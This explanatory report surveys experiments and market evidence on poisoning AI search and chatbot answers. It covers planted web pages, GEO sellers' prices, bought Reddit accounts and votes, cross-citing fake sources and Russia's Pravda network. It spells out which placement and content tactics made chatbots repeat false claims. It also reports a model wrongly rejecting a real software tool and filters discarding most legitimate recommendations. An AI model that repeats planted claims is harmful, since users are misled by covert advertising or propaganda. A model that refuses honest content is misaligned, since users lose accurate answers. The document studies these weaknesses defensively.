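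The researchers also chose each target page after seeing which pages the system retrieved for the test questions. A real attacker could run the open systems to see what they retrieve, but wouldn't know exactly what users would ask. No moderator reviewed the simulated comments, which appeared in search results immediately. Above all, the researchers selected topics where they expected UGC to be common and manipulation to be harmful, so the exposure rates don't apply to questions in general.

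The experiment made the attack harder than necessary by always putting the text at the end of the page and not trying to move it up through replies or votes. But GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a newer one might be harder to fool.

### How newer models treat a planted page

Three other experiments from 2026 tested newer models, but they measured only what happens after the system finds planted content. Luo and Chen saved real search results for their 225 products and services. They replaced a real brand's name with an invented one in the top three pages, then asked 12 models for recommendations. The invented brand appeared in 13–74% of answers, depending on the model.

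Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three search results with invented ones, and the models could run further searches. The success rate ranged from 0% to 31%. Four models appear in both experiments, with very different results:

| Model | Fooled in Luo and Chen's test | Fooled in Chen and colleagues' test |
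|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant model in one experiment and the least resistant in the other. The figures in the last column are averages over six kinds of attack, some of which hardly ever worked, but that can't explain why the order reversed. The experiments covered different topics and used different languages. In Luo and Chen's experiment, the models also had to make a ranked list from the pages they received, without looking anything up. A conditional mention rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and an attacker can't assume it will hold for another topic or product.

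Models seem much easier to fool on subjects they know little about. In Luo and Chen's test, the invented name appeared in 82% of answers about places to eat but only 23% of answers about phones and computers. Models were fooled less often in categories where their brand recommendations agreed before they saw any search results (the correlation between agreement and the fooled rate was −0.65). A model with no firm prior recommendation for the best noodle shop in a city has little to weigh against a false review.

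### One page or several

The claim in Luo and Chen's title holds for some models, but only when an altered page is at the top of the results. For phones, computers and other electronics, one altered page in first place misled the two weakest models 27% of the time. At any lower rank, the success rate across six open models was between 1% and 4%. With three altered pages at the top, the two weakest models gave wrong answers about 58% and 64% of the time for the same kinds of product.

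Chen and colleagues found that position made no significant difference, but they tested it with three planted pages that supported each other, whereas Luo and Chen moved a single page. Agreement between sources may make up for a low rank. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one apparently independent source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source three times had almost no effect. An attacker who wants this advantage has to pay for pages that look unrelated, which costs more than posting the same comment several times.

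Success also depended on the content of the pages. Text hidden in a page's code worked in fewer than 3% of cases on average. A single page from a fake institution worked in 14%, and a fake institution backed up by a review and a forum post that cited it worked in 37%. Some failed attacks still moved the answer in the attacker's direction, including 15% of those in which the pages cited each other.

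*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including some newer models. The agents searched a private collection of about 72,000 real pages and 770 planted ones, and chose which to open. The planted pages promoted invented brands. Some made a bare claim, some worked the claim into an ordinary guide or review, and some also added fake ratings and certificates. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the invented brands it came across 30% of the time after bare claims, 39% after guides and reviews, and 52% after fake evidence. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 were 33%, 48% and 47%, while Kimi K3 stayed between 32% and 38%.

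These rates are in the same range as those for GPT-4o-mini in Zhang and colleagues' study. The tests aren't directly comparable, partly because Bi and colleagues count weak endorsements such as "worth considering" but not neutral mentions. Even so, the similar rates give little reason to think that Zhang and colleagues' results exaggerate the danger because they come from an old model.

### Telling the model to be careful

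Bi and colleagues repeated their test with instructions that warned the agents about unreliable sources. Kimi K3's endorsement rate after bare claims fell from 38% to 11%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 30% to 17%. GPT-5.6's rate hardly changed. The warning increased the amount of text the models processed by 24.5% on average, and by 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a similar warning lowered the success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three models they tried.

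Luo and Chen found the opposite. Telling models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the average fooled rate by 10.5 points, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest that the instruction makes a model think about an invented brand it would otherwise have ignored. But their scoring may account for part of the increase. They counted a model as fooled if its answer contained the brand's name, even if the answer warned the user against the brand. They checked 1,154 such answers and found that almost all were real recommendations, but that number matches the one from the main test, where models weren't told to be sceptical, so the check may not have covered the answers given under the sceptical instruction.

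Being able to check claims may also matter. Luo and Chen's models couldn't search, while Bi and colleagues' agents could, and the warning raised the share of runs in which they found independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. But most of the agents that resisted hadn't found any such evidence, so checking can be only part of the explanation. The effect of reasoning at length before answering also differed between the two experiments. It made models easier to fool when they had only the saved pages, and harder to fool when they could search for more.

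Systems that reject more false content also reject some honest content. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program. When the search results included invented add-ons, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install the fake every time. But Claude also wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases when the search results were clean.

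Luo and Chen measured a similar loss with a filter that allowed only brands the model could have named without searching. It removed 95% of the invented brands, but also 68% of the legitimate recommendations. The filter would also remove an honest company that opened last month, because the model would not know of it yet.

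## Tests on public chatbots

In the experiments so far, researchers altered search results themselves or ran the agents on saved or private pages, so nobody had to get a real search engine to find the planted text. A test on a public chatbot includes that step, because the tester publishes false content on the open web, waits for search engines to find it, and then asks commercial systems about it.

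### Twenty minutes on hot dogs

Germain spent 20 minutes writing his page about hot dogs, according to his BBC article, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). Within 24 hours, the page's claim appeared in ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results. Claude did not repeat it, but Gizmodo points out that Claude may only have been slower to pick it up.

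Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview said none were known for it, and ChatGPT's list of hypothetical champions left Germain out. But The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. The two outlets may have asked at different times or worded the question differently.

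The news coverage may have corrected the answers by itself, although Gizmodo assumes that the developers stepped in. When Gizmodo pressed further, Google's AI described a "misinformation case" involving a journalist it wouldn't name, and ChatGPT linked to follow-ups about the experiment. Both had apparently found the coverage. An advertiser's false claim would rarely attract that much attention, so it could stay in chatbots' answers longer.

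Germain also published a page ranking invented traffic police by hula-hooping skill. After the BBC article came out, a Scientific American host searched for the subject while interviewing him, and Google's AI Overview presented two of the officers as real. The correction to the hot-dog answers had not extended to this page, which was on the same website.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, ran a more commercial test for its Consumer Rights Day programme on 15 March 2026. An industry insider used GEO software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to invent a health-tracking wristband, the Apollo-9, in one afternoon. According to the China Media Project, a research group, the insider spread AI-written reviews by imaginary customers and had imaginary experts promote the product. A popular chatbot was recommending it within hours, and three days later several AI platforms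 recommended it without any prompting.

The later result matters more because the user had not named the product. Someone who asks about the Apollo-9 must already have heard of it, so a seller would first have to advertise the name. Many more people ask which health band to buy. Getting the product into those answers is also harder, because the planted reviews compete with pages about real products.

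The demonstration involved one product and Germain's test involved one page, so neither can be used to estimate a success rate. Journalists are also more likely to report a trick that works than one that doesn't. Business Insider's failed attempt to take Germain's title made the news mainly because his attempt had succeeded.

The trade continued after the broadcast, and Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Sellers check their work much as CCTV did, by asking a chatbot about a type of product, publishing their content, and asking again to see whether the client's brand now appears. Clients may also want the brand to appear consistently when the question is worded differently, which a single demonstration doesn't test.

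### Where the page is published

Two academic teams ran enough live tests to compare conditions. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues invented 56 claims and published one web page about each. One claim, tied to a real air show, was that small aircraft are always red. The study cost $1,080, or about $19 per claim. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page influenced the answer or appeared among its sources in 31% of the 504 responses.

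Success depended mainly on the website:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Submitting a page to Google, which is free and takes a few minutes, raised the average success rate on new websites from zero to 29%. The rate was 56% on the established website, but an attacker would have to own or buy one. The 56% figure is also less certain than it looks, because all 20 of those pages were on one site.

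In Guerra and colleagues' tests, which chatbot was more likely to use or list a planted page depended on the website. On the established website, Gemini did so twice as often as ChatGPT for the same 20 claims. On new websites submitted to Google, ChatGPT did so three times as often as Gemini. Guerra and colleagues found no sign that users could protect themselves by choosing a different model, but this is true only on average, because their statistical analysis doesn't allow the effect of the website to differ between models and these differences largely cancel out. Someone targeting Gemini's users would have good reason to pay for an old domain, but someone targeting ChatGPT's users might gain nothing from it.

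Asking sceptically didn't help much either. The success rate was 28% for sceptical questions and 34% for excited ones, a difference that could be chance. But among answers that used the planted content, 41% included a caution when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Adding two more phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised the success rate from 31% to 39%, so an attacker can gain by teaching people what to search for.

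Pages with statistics, citations and an early summary did no better than pages without them, although the test could have missed a small effect. Similar features did help in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, where the system always received the page. On the live web, the site that publishes a page seems to matter more than how the page is written.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using posts on public platforms. The researchers first put 120 questions to ten AI search services and recorded which sites the answers cited. Twenty sites supplied 71% of the citations in Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but 21% in DeepSeek. Some Chinese services also favoured their owners' sites. ByteDance's Doubao, for example, cited ByteDance sites 13.5 times as often as the other services did. The researchers then tried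 to post on 22 platforms linked to frequently cited sites. On 15, new users faced low or moderate barriers to opening an account and posting.

To test the value of posting on a frequently cited site, the researchers wrote pairs of similar articles about five little-known travel destinations. They posted one article from each pair on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site that the services rarely or never cited. The article on the frequently cited site always showed up in answers first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any service picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citations in a week. Germain's page was also on his own website, but search engines had probably already indexed that site.

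Posting repeatedly on a good site brings diminishing returns. One article on Sohu, a Chinese publishing platform, received 24 citations across the ten services, while 20 articles received 128. The single article and the group of 20 covered different invented subjects, so the comparison is approximate.

### Speed, failures and deletion

Liu and colleagues also measured how quickly each service picked up an invented engineering concept. They published one article about it on each of nine platforms and asked five questions a day for a week. The table counts only the answers from the first day on which a service cited one of the articles.

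| Service | Cited an article | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen | Never | Never |
| DeepSeek | Never | Never |

Yuanbao's figures come from only five answers. Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of its answers but never repeated a planted detail, so counting citations alone would exaggerate the attack's effect on what users read.

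Doubao cited an article on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The fastest result came from a separate test, where the researchers paid a GEO seller $14 to promote an invented research method. The seller published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its planted details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services work.

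The failures had different causes. Qwen never cited the engineering concept, but it cited articles about two other subjects on the first day, so slow indexing can't explain the result. DeepSeek cited nothing in the main test or in a later test with ten more subjects. It also took a smaller share of its citations from its top 20 sites than any other service, which may make it harder to reach through a few platforms.

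The researchers deleted the articles after 11 days. Doubao kept citing the ones about the engineering concept until the test ended four days later, probably from saved copies or an outdated index. So a fetched page can affect answers for at least a few days after it is deleted. But the tests provide little evidence of what it costs to keep a claim in AI answers for months, because researchers remove their posts and journalists expose their own tricks, which cuts the effect short.

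### Invented and contested subjects

Most live tests use invented subjects so that researchers can trace a planted detail to its source without misleading many people. Liu and colleagues also posted about the existing debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. A third set of articles promoted an invented keyboard. Each subject had nine articles and roughly 335 answers over the week.

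| Subject | Services citing an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4 |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3 |

The articles about the invented concept received eight times as many citations as those about the debate. The paper's main comparison shows a smaller gap, 63% against 19%, because it excludes services that never cited an article and days before the first citation. Across all ten services over the full week, the rates were about 39% and 5%. Only about 1% of the answers on the debate repeated a planted detail.

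The keyboard was also invented, but it did much worse than the engineering concept. Questions about comparing or buying keyboards can bring up real products, whereas a made-up engineering term has no competing sources. The result may therefore depend on whether other sources can answer the question, rather than on whether the subject exists. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because there was only one subject of each kind. The measure could also miss an article's influence on contested subjects, because the article could push an answer towards "yes" without the answer repeating its made-up statistic. The researchers didn't test whether the answers' conclusions changed.

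Results also varied widely between invented subjects. In the later test, the researchers published three articles on each of ten subjects, including a snack shop, a television programme and a theme park. Services cited the articles in 32% of 2,100 answers and repeated planted details in 29%. The citation rate for individual subjects ranged from zero to 58%. The only subject never cited was a scented storage box, apparently because the services mistook its name for something else.

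The paper gives a margin of error of two percentage points either way for the 32%, calculated as if all 2,100 answers were independent. The answers cover only ten subjects, so the rate for another ten could easily be very different. The researchers also posted on the three platforms that had worked best in the main test, which makes 32% a favourable case.

Guerra and colleagues also chose favourable subjects. They kept claims only if ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. When they gave a familiar idea a new name, they kept it only if ChatGPT found just the original idea. Every question included the planted term or claim, so the 31% success rate applies to people who have already heard it. The researchers made one exception to their rule of using harmless events, attaching a nonsensical claim to the heavily reported Epstein files, and it appeared in only one of nine answers. Claims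 attached to recent events generally did best, while leading questions about invented conspiracies did worst, possibly because they trigger the models' safeguards.

Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance and politics to avoid causing harm, so their tests provide little evidence about the subjects where false answers could do the most damage. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that researchers at Lasso Security got a made-up medical claim into AI answers using an ordinary-looking website with no hidden code or instructions. The success rate reached 98% "in some cases", which is a best result rather than an average. Lasso also sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious.

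## Prices in the market for influencing AI answers

Companies already pay outsiders to change what chatbots say about them. These prices set a rough floor on what buyers expect to gain, since a business that pays $500 presumably expects at least $500 in extra profit or avoided losses. Sellers' claims about their results deserve much less weight because they are advertising.

The price is an unreliable lower bound on the gain a buyer expects, because a customer who is only trying out the service pays partly to learn whether it works. The Chinese research firm Analysys (易观分析), in *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), dates the real start of the Chinese market to the last quarter of 2025, when most buyers were running tests. The expected gain may also be far above the price, because competition pushes prices towards the seller's costs. A marketing director interviewed for KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* guessed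 in 2025 that at least 500 Chinese firms, and perhaps 1,000, were selling GEO services.

### Charging by the keyword

Chinese GEO firms usually bill by the keyword or question. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one firm quoted 3,600 yuan ($522) a quarter for a single keyword and promised that several AI models would recommend the client within seven working days. According to KrASIA, prices run from several thousand yuan to 100,000 yuan ($14,000).

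A low price is weak evidence that the service works, because a sensible buyer could pay it while expecting the service to fail. At a profit of $50 per sale, as in the earlier worked example, the 3,600-yuan contract pays for itself with 11 extra sales a quarter. A law firm might need only one new client. If that client were worth 36,000 yuan, a one-in-ten chance of winning them would justify the fee.

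The sellers sound much more certain. The news site Huanqiu published the text of CCTV's investigation, which included the Apollo-9 test. In it, the head of one GEO firm, identified only as Mr Wang, said he had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. He showed the reporter some answers, presumably ones he had chosen. He can't keep the top-three promise to more than three clients in the same trade.

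### Where the money goes

KrASIA reports that an agency typically places 40 to 50 articles on web portals and local news sites before results appear. Mr Li, whose company runs the software used in the CCTV test, said the sites charge a few tens of yuan per article. The software cost a few hundred yuan and wrote more than ten articles in one short session, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

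These figures give a rough breakdown of the 3,600-yuan contract. The table assumes 45 articles at 50 yuan each and a software cost of 300 yuan, charged entirely to one client.

| Part of the package | Cost | Share of the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 300 yuan | 8% |
| Placing 45 articles | 2,250 yuan | 63% |
| Left for upkeep, staff and profit | 1,050 yuan | 29% |

The true share for writing is probably lower, because a seller can use the same software for every client. Placing the first batch would cost 1,350 yuan at 30 yuan per article, but at 80 yuan per article it would use up the entire fee.

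The remaining 1,050 yuan would pay for 21 more articles, fewer than two a week for the rest of the quarter. Placement and repetition would take 92% of the fee and leave nothing for staff. A seller on a cheap contract probably has to place fewer articles than KrASIA describes, or post some free on its own accounts, as the insider in the CCTV test did.

More expensive packages include more work on each article. ABKE's *Why do some “GEO” providers quote USD 700* (2026), a page on a GEO seller's website, describes a package at about $700 a month with up to ten posts based on templates. For $7,000 or more, a client gets at least 40 pieces in several languages, two rounds of editing and an analysis of visits to its site. That is at least about $70 per template post and, at the $7,000 price, up to $175 per edited piece.

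Much of the placement money goes to the websites that publish the articles. Mr Li said GEO had brought sudden demand to sites that used to make little profit, and that a site may now publish several hundred of these articles a day. A site that published 300 a day at 50 yuan each would take in 15,000 yuan ($2,200) a day. These sites are in a good position to reject the articles, but they would lose income by doing so.

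### Why sellers keep publishing

Mr Wang said AI platforms change their algorithms every week, which alters the rankings and the pages they pick up, so his firm has to keep supplying new articles. That claim also helps sell subscriptions, but Chen Mo, who runs another GEO agency, made a similar point to KrASIA when explaining why his firm had cut back on the business. He said a model update can wipe out a whole campaign overnight.

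Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* describes how AI systems picked up a 2018 review that complained of high turnover among the marketing agency's account managers. Several review sites had copied the complaint, and it appeared 67 times in answers to questions about the agency. Seer then published a page giving its staff retention rate as 79.2%. Perplexity cited the page the same day, and the complaint appeared only twice more. Perplexity later changed which sources it used and no longer cited the page by February, but publishing the figure again helped.

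A fetched article therefore seems to work for weeks or months at a time, so the client has to keep paying to stay in the answer. At 3,600 yuan a quarter, one keyword costs 14,400 yuan ($2,090) a year. The articles may outlast the contract, though, and end up in later models' training data at no extra cost to the client.

### Answers for investors

Some companies pay to influence what chatbots tell investors about their earnings. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own report, a GEO executive said that listed companies, their PR firms and GEO sellers now meet before results come out. The seller checks how chatbots currently answer questions that investors are likely to ask. It then writes material that supports the company's preferred account and posts it on platforms that AI systems draw on.

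The service costs about 50,000 yuan ($7,250) a quarter, nearly 14 times the price of the single keyword. Clients can also pay 20,000 to 30,000 yuan for a month, which would cover the period around an announcement. For a company worth a billion yuan, the quarterly fee is 0.005% of its market value, so the service would need only a tiny effect on the share price to be worth more than it costs. AI answers about a company's results may also be easy to influence, because few independent articles exist in the first hours after the results appear.

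Sellers guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask a chatbot about the results will see the client's version. They can't verify this, because they can't see the answers investors receive. The guaranteed rate is also far above the success rate of about one in three that researchers achieved in live tests on invented subjects.

### Prices outside China

Western agencies charge much more, though their fees usually cover a wider range of work. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026) lists fees of $10,000 to more than $50,000 a month. Software that only tracks how often a brand appears in AI answers costs from $29 to over $1,000. A client that makes $50 per sale would need 200 extra sales a month to cover the lowest agency fee, so these services suit large companies and sellers of expensive products.

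Brands also pay to place their articles on other organisations' sites. Stacker, a startup that distributes sponsored articles to thousands of publishers, told Axios that its annual recurring revenue had grown from about $1 million in January 2024 to nearly $10 million in March 2026. Recurring revenue is better evidence of demand than a price list because it comes from customers with continuing contracts. However, Stacker's chief executive also says in Axios' *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026) that until the summer of 2025 most clients came for human readers or for links that would help their search rankings, so only part of the growth can be due to AI.

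Reddit is a popular place for covert promotion. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands posting disguised marketing there so that chatbots will mention them. OpenAI and Google's parent company both have deals to use content from its forums. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) collected these prices from sellers on 2 November 2026:

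| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| One comment from an aged account | $0.20 |
| One post from an account with an established reputation | $15 |
| A new account | $0.093 |
| An account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |

Novaknown calculates that 20 upvotes, costing 40 cents in total, would bring a planted post up to the level of posts that chatbots quote, though a search may still not find it.

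Running a campaign costs far more than these items alone. *How Sellers Game Reddit to Control What AI Recommends*, a post on the e-commerce blog My Wife Quit Her Job, reports that agencies charge $12,000 to $20,000 a month to run 40 to 50 Reddit accounts for one client. At Novaknown's prices, 50 accounts from 2022, 500 comments, ten posts and 1,000 upvotes would cost about $300, or 2.5% of the lower fee. The rest pays for the agency's profit and for staff who build up the accounts' reputations and make the conversations look natural. The fees are one blogger's findings, but even if the real fee were a tenth of the lower figure, the bought items would make up only a quarter of it.

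New accounts are cheap on other platforms too. Many sites check that a new user is real by texting a phone number, and sellers offer throwaway numbers that can receive the text. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the price of passing these checks on more than 500 platforms. The Jerusalem Post reports that a number typically costs less than 30 US cents. The 2022 Reddit account costs six times as much as a new one, probably because moderators and spam filters treat new accounts more strictly.

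Reddit's enforcement raises the effective price of votes because it removes some of the votes people buy. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, worth about $40,000 at two cents each. But even if Reddit removed nine in ten of a buyer's votes, each surviving vote would cost only 20 cents. Losing an account that took months to build would hurt an agency more.

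Paid Wikipedia editing can cost thousands of dollars per article. Smallbones (2025), in *Emails from a paid editing client*, reports that a city councillor's office in Portland, Oregon, paid a PR firm $6,400 of public money to help update an article. Wikipedia allows paid editing if the editor discloses it, so this fee may not be the price of covert work. The fee also covers help with a whole article rather than a single edit.

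The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has alleged that Portland Communications, a London PR firm, commissioned undisclosed Wikipedia edits for prominent clients between 2016 and 2024. *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages* includes the company's reply that it has no relationship with the firm said to have made many of the edits and that it strictly follows platforms' rules. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them. That helps explain why a client would pay thousands for a few sentences, which also need no upkeep if nobody reverses them.

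### Marketing, deception and smears

Much of what GEO firms sell is ordinary publicity. Analysys advises companies to publish accurate, well-organised, up-to-date information on their own websites and name their sources. This can help a chatbot's users as well as the company. Other firms forge authoritative reports and invent experts, according to the Chinese newspaper article *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026). The article contrasts "white hat" with "black hat" GEO, terms borrowed from hacking.

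Much of the trade falls between these extremes. Agencies told KrASIA that they avoid articles about a single brand, because AI systems often filter out anything that looks like an advertisement. Instead, they put the client into a product comparison or a longer story. Every sentence in such an article may be true, but the reader doesn't know that the client paid for it. One seller told CCTV that people trust AI answers because they don't realise they are seeing advertising. By contrast, the advertisements that OpenAI began showing in ChatGPT in February 2026 carry a "Sponsored" label.

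To show how claims become exaggerated, Mr Li said the best company in Beijing would like to call itself the best in northern China. He said every business wants to be the only one "poisoning" the answers, the term Chinese sellers and journalists use for planting false information.

Outsiders often can't tell a paid recommendation from a sincere one. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six Reddit knife forums. For one brand, 5% of the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with about 8% expected by chance. That concentration looks suspicious, but the accounts were on average 4.5 years old and had posted in as many different forums as a comparison group. They could be paid promoters with well-built accounts or people who really like the brand.

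Honest users may lose out when moderators can't tell their posts from promotion. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of a biohacking forum banned all new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were covertly promoting both there to influence chatbots' answers.

Some GEO firms also offer to damage a client's competitors. CGTN, a Chinese state channel, reports that they feed AI systems false information about rival brands. Mr Li said his trade could do this for companies that can't get themselves recommended. In his example, a chatbot names five phone brands, or ten at most. A manufacturer that may spend 100 million yuan a year on advertising would readily spend a few million on poisoning, he said. Caixin Global reports that the service for company earnings can also be used to plant damaging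 information about competitors.

An attacker gains more from a smear when it has fewer rivals. In a market with two sellers, customers who abandon the victim go to the attacker. With ten equal sellers, the attacker pays for the whole campaign but gets only about a ninth of the lost sales, because the other eight sellers share the rest. The victim may then hire a GEO firm to repair the damage, so smears also create demand for defensive work. One old review was enough to change what AI systems said about Seer, which suggests that a smear needs very little material.

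### How big the market is

Estimates of the market's size disagree so much that they are of little use:

| Estimate | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| China, Analysys | 2025 | 250 million yuan |
| China, iiMedia | 2025 | 34.9 billion yuan |
| China, Analysys | 2026 forecast | 3 billion yuan |
| China, iiMedia | 2026 forecast | 94.2 billion yuan |
| World, iiMedia | 2025 | $11.3 billion |
| World, iiMedia | 2030 forecast | $266.3 billion |
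| World, Global Info Research | 2031 forecast | $7.3 billion |

Lv reports the figures from iiMedia, a Chinese market research firm, and Caixin Global reports the figure from Global Info Research. For China in 2025, iiMedia's estimate is 140 times Analysys's. iiMedia's worldwide figure for 2025 is also higher than Global Info Research's forecast for 2031. It is also in doubt when the market started. Cheng, writing for Jiemian News, cites the research firm iResearch's estimate that the Chinese market grew 215% in the second quarter of 2025, two quarters before Analysys thinks it properly began.

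iiMedia and Analysys may be counting different things, such as covert articles alone or all marketing aimed at AI systems. A rough check favours Analysys's lower figure. If 1,000 firms shared iiMedia's 34.9 billion yuan, each would take in about 35 million yuan a year. A firm with 200 clients, the number Mr Wang claims, would need every client to pay for 12 keywords all year. Analysys's 250 million yuan comes to 250,000 yuan per firm, or about 70 single-keyword contracts for one quarter. The number of firms is one marketing director's guess, but the true number would have to be many times higher for iiMedia's total to imply a typical firm's revenue.

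Large estimates also help people who have something to sell. The Chinese newspaper article on "white hat" and "black hat" GEO reports that shares of some leading GEO-related companies nearly doubled in a month in early 2026. Analysys has a commercial interest too, since it rates GEO suppliers and recommends that buyers consult its ratings.

### What the buyer can't check

A client can see that a seller has published 45 articles, but checking whether the articles changed any AI answers is much harder. Chen told KrASIA that one client appeared consistently when his agency tested the questions, but competitors appeared instead when the client tried the same questions on another device. The wording of a question, the time, the user's location and earlier conversations can all change the answer, so a seller can report only the tests that went well.

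Sellers can also choose a measure that makes their results sound better than they are. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, or about 110. A seller could truthfully say that ChatGPT had fetched a client's page even if ChatGPT never cited it.

The effect on sales is even harder to measure. Liu Xun, chief executive of the AI search company Bocha AI, told KrASIA that a GEO seller would have no answer if asked whether the service had really raised a client's sales. He estimated that an app with a million daily users might produce 10,000 queries about a particular brand, and that very few would lead to a purchase. In the earlier worked example, 10,000 questions were worth about $1,530, assuming that 1% of readers who saw the name would act. If Liu is right about purchases, the true value could be a small fraction of that.

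Some clients would also have appeared in the answers without paying. In the skincare experiment, models always chose the well-known brand until a rival made false claims. A GEO firm with famous clients could therefore show impressive results without doing anything. The firm could measure its effect by promoting a random half of a group of similar products and comparing how often chatbots recommend each half. Analysys advises buyers to be cautious with suppliers that have no data on results, but a firm whose clients are renewing their contracts has little reason to run a test that might show those clients are wasting their money.

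## Campaigns found in the wild: propaganda, fraud and protest

People who plant content for a government, a scam or a cause rarely publish what they spend. Outsiders can find the pages and question chatbots, but they have to infer what the pages cost and whether the pages changed the answers. A falsehood in an answer may come from a page aimed at AI systems, an ordinary dishonest page that a search happened to return, or a hallucination by the model.

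### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, says the network is run by TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. The sites do little reporting and mostly translate articles from other pro-Kremlin sources in bulk.

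The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day, or over 3.6 million a year. Daily Declaration (2025) notes that the group thought the estimate was probably too low, because its sample left out some of the most active sites.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network's real target is chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic, usually called LLM grooming, involves filling the web with text in the hope that developers will train models on it or that chatbots will find it when they search.

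Nobody seems to have published what the network spends. NewsGuard calls it "well-funded", but the volume alone doesn't show that. The researchers who planted vaccine misinformation paid $5 for 2,000 articles, and at that price 3.6 million articles would cost $9,000. Registering 150 domain names at an assumed $15 each would add $2,250. Staff and servers probably cost much more than the text, but a small team could run a network of this size.

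### One answer in three, or one in twenty

In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity, using 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 450 answers, or three questions per story for each chatbot. All ten repeated false stories, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources.

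Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions from Manchester and Bern. Because chatbots' answers vary, they asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

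Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. In four answers, the chatbot used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

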